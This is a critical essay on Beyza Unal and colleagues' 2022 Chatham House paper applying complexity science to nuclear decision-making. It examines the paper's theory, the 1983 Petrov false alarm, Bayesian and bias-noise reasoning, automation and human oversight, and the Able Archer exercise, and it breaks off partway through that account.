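# Beyza Unal's complexity approach to uncertainty in nuclear decision-making

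## The 2022 Chatham House paper and its use of complexity science

*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) is a research paper about how people make decisions on nuclear weapons, both in crises and in routine policymaking. Beyza Unal wrote it with Julia Cournoyer, Calum Inverarity and Yasmin Afina, and Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, published it on 7 March 2022. They treat nuclear policy as a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part separately. They argue that governments have relied too heavily on the assumption that decision-makers are rational. Their evidence comes from three incidents: a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise that November, and the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

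Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an action by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has dominated thinking about nuclear policy since the 1960s, and during the Cold War both superpowers built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The theory usually assumes a rational decision-maker on each side, who has ordered preferences and chooses the option that best serves them given the available information. Such a decision-maker would not attack if doing so meant certain destruction in return. Unal and colleagues doubt that people under pressure decide like this. They also doubt that the system around those people is orderly enough to manage through analysis alone, which is why they draw on complexity science.

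### Authors and origins

In 2022 Unal was deputy director of Chatham House's International Security Programme, working on nuclear policy, cyber security and emerging technology. According to an older Chatham House biography, she had earlier worked in a strategic analysis branch at NATO. The institute's web page for the paper names only Unal and Cournoyer as authors and lists both as former staff. In 2022 Cournoyer was a research assistant and Afina a research analyst in Unal's programme, while Inverarity had already moved to the Open Data Institute. Afina later returned to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, and a conference programme from UNIDIR (2025) lists Afina as a researcher in security and technology.

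The paper builds on *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House study in which Patricia Lewis and three co-authors examined incidents that, by some accounts, came close to nuclear use. They analysed these cases in terms of risk and concluded that individual judgment had often averted disasters that sloppy practices had made more likely. Lewis published a chapter on nuclear weapons as a "wicked problem" in 2019 and later commented on drafts of the 2022 paper. Her earlier work had therefore covered both the paper's cases and one of its two main theoretical ideas.

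The MacArthur Foundation and the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs funded the project. Most of the experts consulted were historians of the Cold War and specialists on Russian forces, among them the journalist David Hoffman, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive and the analyst Pavel Podvig. Rahul Jandial, a neurosurgeon, advised on thinking under pressure. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, and Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, contributed through a research meeting, and both have written work directly relevant to whether the framework is sound.

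### Complex systems and wicked problems

Unal and colleagues define a complex system as one with a moderate to large number of sub-units that affect one another in a non-linear way. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, so doubling the push doubles the response. In a non-linear system, a small change can have a large effect and a large change hardly any, and the behaviour of the whole is more than the sum of what the parts do. Behaviour that appears only at the level of the whole is called "emergent". Some complex systems also adapt, as their parts learn or change their behaviour through feedback from each other and the environment. The paper's examples include the brain, an ant colony, social networks and space shuttle programmes.

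Slime mould illustrates the idea. It is the most detailed example in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a report by Toton and Scouras (2019) from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The mould consists of single cells, which release a chemical and move towards higher concentrations of it. When food runs out, millions of them begin to crawl as one body. Biologists looked for cells that directed the others and never found any. Two equations, one for the density of cells and one for the concentration of the chemical, are enough to describe the behaviour. The first has a term that multiplies the two quantities, so doubling both makes that term four times as large while every other term only doubles. The cells move independently when this term is negligible and collectively when it is large.

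A complicated system also has many parts, but they behave in patterned ways. Toton and Scouras give the example of a Swiss watch. Unal and colleagues say that analysis can establish cause and effect in such a system, and that standard procedures can manage it. They take part of this contrast from a 2007 management article by David Snowden and Mary Boone, who sort the situations leaders face into simple, complicated, complex and chaotic, with a fifth category for cases where it is unclear which applies. Complicated situations contain "known unknowns", risks that people can identify beforehand without knowing their full effect. Complex situations contain "unknown unknowns", and people understand what happened only afterwards.

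To this the authors add an idea from planning theory. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term "wicked problem" in 1973 for a problem whose stakeholders disagree on what it is and which has no final test of a solution. Unal and colleagues list six of its traits:

- People can explain the causes in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
- Remedies are good or bad, never true or false.
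- There is no immediate or ultimate test of a remedy.
- Every attempt has consequences for the system, which rules out trial and error.
- Each wicked problem may be a symptom of another.
- The decision-maker has no right to be wrong, because so much may follow from a mistake.

The paper's case for putting nuclear policy in this class is mainly a series of disputed questions: whether nuclear weapons guarantee against large-scale war, whether a launch decision should involve more people as a check or fewer for speed, and whether the treaty banning nuclear weapons helps or undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. These disputes are real, but the paper also says that nuclear problems depend on political judgment "just like other policy issues", so the label doesn't identify anything peculiar to nuclear weapons. Some of the paper's questions also look at least partly answerable. For instance,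 evidence could tell us a good deal about which measures reduce misperception in a crisis. A list of disagreements is therefore not enough to establish the paper's conclusion that nobody truly knows who is right.

Wickedness and complexity are also different properties. Wickedness concerns what people want and how they describe their problem, while complexity concerns how a system behaves. An ant colony, for example, is complex but isn't a wicked problem for anyone. The paper tends to treat the two as the same, and its definition of complexity science is correspondingly loose: the study of different disciplines, examples from them, and wicked problems, with the aim of revisiting nuclear policy. The definition leaves out the tools, such as simulation and the study of networks, that a specialist would probably name first.

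Unal and colleagues draw on both traditions without reconciling them, which matters in practice because the two give opposite advice. Snowden and Boone's *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* recommends probing first in a complex situation, which means trying something and watching what happens. Rittel and Webber's traits of wicked problems rule this out. In a nuclear crisis, Rittel and Webber's advice is surely safer, and following it would limit probing to exercises and simulations, though exercises can carry risks too, as NATO's Able Archer exercise did in 1983.

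### Where the paper finds complexity

"Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making" compares today's policymaking to three-dimensional chess. The first dimension is the issue itself, which is nuclear weapons policy together with new technology. The second is the security environment, and the third is the individual decisions of leaders and officials. Bureaucratic politics and domestic concerns add further layers. A foreign ministry and a defence ministry in the same country may disagree about what the problem is, and every government, democratic or authoritarian, has to accommodate concerns at home. The paper argues that these layers interact. For example, a doctrine shapes how a duty officer reads an alarm, and the officer's report may change what a government does.

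Unal and colleagues contrast the Cold War security environment with today's. During the Cold War, an analyst mostly had to understand two powers, each of which based its policy on the other's capabilities and intentions. From the 1960s, arms control treaties made both powers easier to understand. Now more states have access to strategic weapons, private companies invest in the relevant technology, and rivals compete in missiles, quantum computing, sensors and space weapons at the same time. Cyber operations and artificial intelligence affect the systems that command nuclear forces. States also disagree about the purpose of nuclear weapons, with some promising never to use them first and others arguing that such a promise would weaken deterrence.

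The paper went to press around the time Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days after the invasion, Russia announced a high alert of its nuclear forces. On 3 January, the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

The number of players and technologies does seem to have grown, but it is less clear that the Cold War was as simple as the paper's contrast with today requires. The paper calls threat perception in that period "static", yet its account of 1983 describes Soviet fear of a surprise attack rising over several years. Two of its three incidents come from the Cold War, and the third from the relatively friendly 1990s. The incidents may show that dangerous confusion is possible with only two main players, but they cannot show that the danger has grown with the number of players.

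### What "chaotic" means

Unal and colleagues warn against confusing complex systems with chaotic ones, but their statement that in a chaotic system "there is no cause-and-effect relationship" is mathematically wrong. A chaotic system in the mathematical sense is deterministic, meaning that its present state exactly determines the next one. It is chaotic because small initial differences grow until they make any long-range forecast unreliable.

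A simple calculation shows this. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.200, the first step always gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. Starting from 0.201, it gives about 0.642.

| Steps taken | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
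| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |

Each number determines the next, with no randomness. Even so, an error of a thousandth in the starting value would grow to more than a quarter of the whole range after eight steps.

The mistake probably comes from the management literature, though the authors give no citation for the sentence. Just before it, they quote a mathematical definition of chaos theory. In the next paragraph, they draw on Snowden and Boone, who use "chaotic" to describe emergencies such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which cause and effect shift so constantly that a leader cannot determine them and must first act to restore some order. The authors seem to have carried this sense into a passage about mathematics and overstated it, treating relationships that nobody can determine as relationships that do not exist.

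The case studies don't depend on this point. It matters more for the authors' hope that nuclear policy can learn from mathematical modelling. Nobody could usefully model a system without causes, but a chaotic system allows decent short-term forecasts, as the first six steps in the table show. The authors also cite the "butterfly effect", in which minor changes have major impacts, as a feature of complex systems. The phrase comes from chaos theory, and the table shows a small example of the effect.

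### Is a nuclear command system complex?

Ford's objection is more serious, and the authors had it before they published. In *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, remarks for a Chatham House event on 13 December 2021, Ford (2021) distinguished the everyday sense of "complex", which is "very complicated", from the technical one. In the technical sense, a complex system's elements must differ from one another, affect one another, and change their behaviour in response to what the others choose. They must do all this to a significant degree, but not so much that the system becomes chaotic.

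In Ford's view, international security easily passes this test. States are numerous and unequal, they compete in many ways at once, and technology keeps changing the terms of competition in ways that neither they nor an outside observer can predict. Ford does not think the same is true of a force posture, meaning the weapons that a state fields and how it keeps them ready. Ford accepts that the elements of a posture and its command system are connected, but sees little adaptation among them, and so calls them complicated rather than complex. Unal and colleagues describe command-and-control architectures in passing as complex systems that interact non-linearly, but give no argument there that would answer Ford's objection.

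Toton and Scouras had argued in 2019 that the US deterrence system is complex in the formal sense. They used five features of complexity from the physiologist Eugene Yates: many components, significant interactions, non-linearity, parts of different kinds, and parts that can act outside central control, as a submarine does when it is out of contact. They relied on two incidents from 1962. In one, a B-52 carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons flew the wrong course over Alaska and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground station caught the error. In the other, during the Cuban missile crisis, a base in California launched a test missile without Washington's knowledge while crews were readying the missiles around it for nuclear use.

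This does not refute Ford. Toton and Scouras hold that any one of the five marks is sufficient, so a large enough number of parts would make a system complex, which could undermine their own contrast with the watch. Ford's objection rests on adaptation, which is not one of the marks. In the bomber case, a small navigational error could have led to war, but that depended on how the Soviet Union responded to the intruder. The case is therefore evidence about two armed states facing each other, a system Ford already accepts is complex. The better reply to Ford is that command systems contain people, and people adapt. When an officer learns to distrust a new satellite, one part of the system changes its response to another.

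Leveson's (2019) *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* suggests that the definition may matter less than it seems. She observes that engineers have traditionally assumed that accidents begin when a component fails, so they divide a system into parts, estimate how reliable each one is, and combine the results. This works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways an analyst can examine pair by pair. She thinks most nuclear command systems no longer meet these conditions, so a system can be unsafe even when every component is perfectly reliable.

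Her clearest example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the landing legs and the software both worked as designed. The legs produced a spurious signal when they deployed during descent, which was expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Leveson also presents an analysis of the US missile defence system, which is closer to the subject, with the real design disguised. The launch station reports whether a simulator or a live interceptor is attached, so that test commands will not reach a real weapon. But the report takes a moment to arrive, and in that time the fire-control computer could send a test command to a live launcher.

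None of this requires parts that learn or adapt. Ford may well be right that a command system is only complicated in the technical sense, but it could still have accidents of this kind. The paper's own definition, under which analysis and standard procedure are enough to manage a complicated system, is therefore too reassuring. Leveson's argument only partly supports the paper, however. She credits the absence of an accidental launch so far mostly to conservative engineering, with simple mechanical devices and little software in critical functions, and she wants designers to remove complexity. Unal and colleagues do ask for straightforward designs, but they mainly urge policymakers to embrace complexity as a way of thinking.

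### Critical nodes, and the missing model

The paper's method for analysing its three incidents draws little on this theory. For each incident, the paper describes the political climate and reconstructs the sequence of events and decisions. It then identifies "critical nodes", moments at which a different decision or circumstance could have changed the outcome, and sketches the alternative pathways that might have followed, before drawing lessons for policy. Some nodes are choices by a particular officer, and others are the behaviour of a machine. Still others are standing arrangements, such as a doctrine on how much evidence of attack must precede a launch, which don't really fit the definition of a node as a moment. Two of the incidents come from the same tense year and one from a calmer time, so that the paper can examine how much political tension matters.

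The method is useful for showing where a safeguard might go, but it is a weak measure of danger. A counterfactual is only as good as the claim about what would have happened next, and the paper says that outcomes could "easily" have followed without giving a probability for any of them. All three cases ended without nuclear use, and the paper does not compare them with routine alarms that worried nobody. It also sets aside the debate over which incidents were truly close calls as not pertinent to its analysis. This is hard to accept, because a node is critical only if the other branch would have led to a different outcome, and much of the debate is about whether it would have.

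Building a model would require stating such assumptions explicitly. Unal and colleagues point to climate and health policy, which already use models of complex systems, and recommend bringing mathematical modellers together with nuclear specialists. They do not build a model themselves. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler had earlier modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would launch after misreading a false alarm, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They used fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it, and Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random around an average rate.

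In the simplest model of this type, serious false alarms occur λ times a year on average, and each has an independent probability p of ending in a launch. The chance of at least one launch in T years is then 1 − e^(−λpT). An account of critical nodes in effect describes what goes into p, namely the chances that the warning looks genuine, that the officer on duty believes it, and that the leadership acts on it. These chances are hard to estimate, and multiplying them as though they were independent would repeat the error that Leveson warns about. Toton and Scouras, who also want models, recommend simple ones that capture selected features of the system. They agree with an earlier scientific advisory report that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never happened.

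## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre, told headquarters that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise American attack. Unal and colleagues use the incident to show how much may depend on an officer who ranks well below those who decide whether to launch.

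### The night at Serpukhov-15

The control centre was at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement southwest of Moscow. Its satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched American missile fields for infrared light from rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, but these could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that the satellites might extend this to 30.

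Petrov knew Oko well. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the centre. The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

Petrov recalled the alarm thirty years later in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov looked for confirmation, but bad weather ruled out a visual check. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. They were only a support service, though, and his instructions were to go by the computer. He telephoned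 headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was sure of this only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm:

- He understood that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, and five missiles were far too few.
- All five seemed to come from a single base.
- Neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed a launch.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he doubted that this was possible in the conditions that night.
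- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.

He also spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut, and this phrase became the best-known part of the story.

Sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the alarm. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km above the earth and viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb more reflected sunlight before it reached the sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up. High clouds over the base would then reflect sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted one launch after another.

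Forden and colleagues call the reflection explanation a guess, while Unal and colleagues report it as the finding of later assessments. It fits the geometry, and the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite the next year to view the same fields from another angle. But it fits less well with the 2022 paper's statement that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched. A reflection that depended on one satellite's position should not have produced matching readings from the others, so one of the two accounts may be wrong.

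### What rests on Petrov's memory

The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in a memoir. Nobody kept a log that night. Unal and colleagues acknowledge that Petrov's recollections are the only record of what he and his superiors said to each other, and that their account relies mainly on his published interviews. The earliest interview they cite dates from 1999, more than 15 years after the event.

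The accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", while the BBC reports that he telephoned headquarters. Unal and colleagues cannot tell whether he discussed the data with his superiors or only gave them his conclusion. Petrov told the BBC that he was later reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. Forden and colleagues report that he believed investigators wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

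None of this suggests that Petrov invented anything. Votintsev's memoir confirms that there was an alarm, and the satellite's position that night makes a false one plausible. Petrov's account of his reasons is less certain, because a person who has explained a decision many times may remember it as more orderly than it was. Any claim about what he was thinking, including the paper's, has to rest on that account.

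### Three critical nodes

The paper's first critical node is the warning system. Twelve Oko satellites had failed by then, so both Petrov and the General Staff had reason to distrust it. It is unclear whether Petrov could have stopped the alarm from going further. The journalist David Hoffman reported that the launch warnings came so fast that an alert reached the General Staff automatically before Petrov could judge it. Forden and colleagues think this possible, because Petrov recalled officers calling him for more information. If this happened, Petrov was advising superiors who already knew of the alarm.

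The second node is the Soviet launch posture. A state that launches on warning fires when its sensors indicate an attack, while one that launches under attack waits for stronger evidence. Unal and colleagues believe the Soviet Union had a launch-under-attack posture. They argue that launching on warning would have shortened or eliminated the 8 to 15 minutes available for checks.

The third is Petrov's character and training. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Unal and colleagues think his scientific background led him to examine the data more critically than a colleague might have. Petrov thought so too, and told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, while the others were soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. This is hard to check, and "civilian" may be misleading, since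 he had graduated from a military engineering academy in Kyiv. His experience with the software seems a more convincing explanation, because it gave him specific grounds for thinking that an alert could be too clean.

### How close it came to a launch

Pavel Podvig, whom Unal and colleagues consulted, disputes the BBC article's claim that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." The air defence command, the General Staff and the national leadership would each have considered the alarm after Petrov. Even if all of them had believed it, their first step would have been a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet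 soil before giving the order itself. False alarms were also fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them.

Podvig seems to have become more sceptical over time. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the Soviet launch arrangements as unclear. In contrast to Podvig's later scepticism, Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who knew Petrov, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated.

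Podvig's account seems stronger, because it explains what would have happened at each stage, and because radar would have detected real missiles within minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But a procedure only describes what officials are supposed to do, and nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done in 1983.

Unal and colleagues make two claims about the false alarm that are hard to reconcile. They write in one passage that it "could very easily have resulted in retaliation in the form of nuclear war", and in another that Petrov's report averted a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. The second claim is much more modest and agrees with Podvig. It is also the only one that fits their second node, because a state that waits for more evidence than a satellite alarm would not easily have gone to war over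 this alarm.

### How much one alarm should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an officer might reasonably doubt a reliable system. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the system raises an alarm 90% of the time when there is an attack, and on 1 in 1,000 nights when there isn't.

In 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, and 90 of them would set off the alarm. The other nights would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of all alarms would be real. The share is this low because attacks are so rare, even though the system is right on 99.9% of quiet nights. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely something was beforehand with how well the new evidence fits it.

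The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If political tension raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would mean a 47% chance that the attack was real, close to the 50-50 odds Petrov gave in interviews. He also pointed to the small number of missiles. If a report of only five launches were 20 times as likely from a fault as from a real attack, the figure would fall to about 4%. The missing radar confirmation would lower it further. The fourth and fifth launches would add little evidence of a real attack, since a single fault could produce all five.

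As far as anyone knows, Petrov did not do this arithmetic, but the reasons he gave are the kind of evidence it uses. They also suggest that his 50-50 figure was either too high or a way of saying he wasn't sure.

What an officer should do depends on more than the probability of an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a 2018 article on Bayesian early warning, treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risks of a false alert and a missed one, given how much time the response plans need. A 4% chance of nuclear attack would surely justify waking a general but could not justify a launch. If leaders intend to wait for more evidence anyway, an officer can pass on doubts with little risk.

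Unal and colleagues also use the example to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as supporting what one already believes. They argue that mistrust between the superpowers made the warning more credible than it would have been at other times. But someone with good reason to think an attack more likely should take an alarm more seriously. This becomes a bias when the fear is exaggerated, or when people let it distort the evidence, for instance by ignoring radars that show no missiles. Petrov took the lack of radar confirmation into account, so his decision is at best an example of avoiding the bias.

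### Bias and noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, as when two judges give very different sentences for the same crime. Unal and colleagues take the distinction from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Bias and noise can be measured separately. Suppose five officers each estimate the chance that an alarm is real, and the right answer is 20 per cent.

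| Officer | Estimate | Squared distance from the right answer (20) | Squared distance from the group's average (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 900 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 1,600 | 100 |
| E | 70 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Average | 50 | 1,100 | 200 |

The officers' mean squared error is 1,100. Their average estimate is 30 points too high, so bias accounts for 30², or 900. The remaining 200 is noise, the spread of their estimates around that average. If they averaged their estimates, they would eliminate the noise, but their shared answer of 50 would still be 30 points too high. If each officer learned to subtract 30, that would remove only the bias.

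An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving several people the same case and comparing their responses. Unal and colleagues recommend such "noise audits", along with checklists and standard procedures. They also ask when an officer should alert superiors to a problem in a command centre, and these methods could well help answer that.

Their own case, however, shows that reducing noise is safe only when the procedure itself is sound. If Petrov was right that his colleagues would have reported an attack, then the outcome depended on who was on duty, which is what noise means. A stricter procedure would have made the officers more consistent, but the procedure in force required them to trust the computer, so they would all have made the same mistake that night. Unal and colleagues praise standard procedures as a cure for noise and also praise Petrov for acting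 "in spite of" them, without discussing the conflict.

### Obedience to people and to machines

The paper also discusses conformity bias, which it defines as following the orders of higher authorities without questioning them. Psychologists would more often call this obedience and use "conformity" for going along with one's peers. The paper's example is Stanley Milgram's experiment of the 1960s, which it describes inaccurately. Unal and colleagues write that Milgram divided 40 participants into "teachers", who gave electric shocks, and "students", who pretended to receive them, and that 65% of participants gave the maximum shock. In fact all 40 participants were teachers, the student was Milgram's accomplice, and 26 of the 40 went up to 450 volts. The paper's main text adds that the participants were "knowingly harming other people", but they only believed they were harming someone.

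These errors don't affect the general point that people often obey authority. But Petrov's situation differed from Milgram's setting because no superior was in the room urging him to confirm the attack. The pressure came from a computer and from a rule that gave its output priority. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) more precisely describes Petrov's case as one of resisting automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system.

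### Intuition against reason

Unal and colleagues explain Petrov's gut feeling using Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. They think Petrov probably made a definite choice without being conscious of it, and may have been unaware of the uncertainty. In support, they quote Kahneman's statement that System 1 does not keep track of the alternatives it rejects, and that doubt belongs to System 2.

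This conflicts with what Petrov said. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* quotes him recalling that he was "only 50/50" when he had to decide. He therefore remembered being in doubt, which on Kahneman's account points to System 2. Elsewhere Unal and colleagues say that he used both systems, which is more plausible. They also observe that people who act on a gut feeling generally cannot say why, whereas Petrov could give at least five reasons.

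Petrov may have found those reasons afterwards. The paper cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral reasoning often serves to justify a judgment already made by intuition, and interviews given decades later cannot rule this out for Petrov. But expert intuition consists largely of recognising familiar patterns, so an engineer who had been debugging the computer for weeks could have sensed that an alert looked wrong before working out why. The story therefore gives little support to trusting gut feelings in general, since an officer without his knowledge might have felt just as strongly that the attack was real.

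Unal and colleagues also claim that a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, found intuition and analysis to be "a continuum of each other". The study they cite concluded that the two are independent. In *Meta-analytic Investigations of the Relation Between Intuition and Analysis* (2015), Wang, Highhouse and colleagues combined 80 sets of results covering 27,501 people, found no correlation between intuition and analysis, and rejected the idea that they are opposite ends of one scale. Their work concerns thinking styles, meaning how much a person tends to rely on each, so it cannot show how the two interact within a single decision. It does allow for someone who relies heavily on both.

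Another meta-analysis, *Thinking Styles and Decision Making*, would have served the paper better because it dealt with time pressure. It found that time pressure weakened the link between a reflective style and good performance, but not the link between an intuitive style and good performance. The effects were small, with correlations between reflection and performance of at most 0.18. The finding on time pressure lends some support to the paper's view that decisions in a crisis differ from ordinary ones.

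The paper's account of the brain is weaker still. It attributes to "medical science" the idea that the left hemisphere handles logic and the right handles hunches and visual patterns, but cites a 1987 article by Herbert Simon in a management journal. The hemispheres do specialise to some extent, most clearly in language, but reasoning and intuition each use both. The analysis of Petrov's decision does not depend on this passage, and the paper would be better without it.

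### Automation and human oversight

Unal and colleagues expect states to automate more of their nuclear command systems, and they argue from this case that human oversight must remain. Programmers could teach a warning system that a first strike with only five missiles is unlikely, but they could not include every possible event or be sure that a system trained in one environment would work in another. Oko's designers, for example, chose the viewing angle to reduce reflected sunlight, but if the sunlight explanation is correct, that same angle made possible the rare alignment that set off the alarm.

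The Soviet response was mainly technical. Engineers changed the hardware and software and apparently added a satellite with a different view. A human check also needs information beyond the computer's conclusion, because a person who sees only that conclusion can do little more than repeat it. Petrov could compare the alert with the radar reports and with what he knew of American strategy and the software.

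Artificial intelligence could make the last of these comparisons harder. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, says that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. An officer in Petrov's position might then have no grounds for judging an alert too clean. Letting only humans order a launch would not solve this problem, because they could still be relying on a warning that nobody could question.

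## The Able Archer exercise of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Petrov had most of the information he needed at his own post, but people in the 2022 paper's other two incidents depended on information that other offices collected and passed on. In November 1983, Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert around the time of Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. An American intelligence officer advised against raising the alert level in response. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, although Norway had announced the launch a month earlier.

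### Operation RYaN

Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB before he became Soviet leader, launched Operation RYaN in 1981 because he feared a surprise American attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, were to watch the West for signs that it was preparing to attack. Unal and colleagues write that KGB officers in Britain had to report whether the government was seeking more blood donations or paying high prices for blood. A 1984 East German list of such signs also included unusually full car parks in Washington and the mass slaughter of livestock.

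That list appears in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) by the historian Simon Miles, who thinks other historians have greatly overrated RYaN. He describes it as a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. The KGB sent preliminary instructions to some foreign posts only in February 1983, and the Warsaw Pact services did not settle the full list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made.

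Soviet officers were already collecting reports for a computer system that was unfinished and so could not have warned their leaders of war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that posts abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Officers at his own post ignored the requests at first, but complied once they realised that Moscow was serious. Under such a rule, an analyst in Moscow would receive the alarming information without the sender's doubts. The rule is better evidence of an institutional fault than the odd choice of indicators, though it rests largely on Gordievsky's word.

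### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul via Alaska. All 269 people on board died. An autopilot error had taken the airliner off course towards the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet radar operators were tracking an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft. When the two aircraft crossed paths on the radar, the operators lost the RC-135 and began tracking the airliner instead.

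Ground controllers tried to identify the intruder by counting its engines, but both types had four, and the weather was poor. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that the aircraft had flashing lights. This should have raised doubts, since an aircraft on a secret mission would have little reason to fly with flashing lights, but the controllers did not use this evidence, and Osipovich received the order to fire. Petrov, by contrast, looked for evidence against his alarm less than four weeks later and gave it weight.

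Unal and colleagues call this a good illustration of decision-making under uncertainty, but they treat it as background to the false alarm. It deserves more attention because it is the only episode in their account where human judgment failed and people died. It also changed Soviet policy. According to Miles, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, decided on 24 November that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

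### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters practised procedures and exchanged messages without moving large numbers of troops. In the 1983 scenario, the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons, then with a limited nuclear strike on cities in Eastern Europe, and finally with an all-out attack.

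For the 1983 exercise, NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British intelligence report of March 1984 quoted by the National Security Archive (2025). In earlier exercises, NATO forces were notionally at the highest alert from the start, but in 1983 they moved up to it through several stages. Unal and colleagues add that there were long radio silences, a transfer of command to an alternate headquarters, and talk of "nuclear strikes" on open frequencies. Robert McFarlane, the US national security adviser, removed President Reagan and Vice-President Bush from the exercise beforehand, which probably made it look less threatening.

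*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) gives the most detailed American account of the Soviet response. Leonard Perroots wrote the memorandum when he left his post as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1983 he was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe. On 5 November he read a signals intelligence report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to fly within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

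One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested preparation for war.

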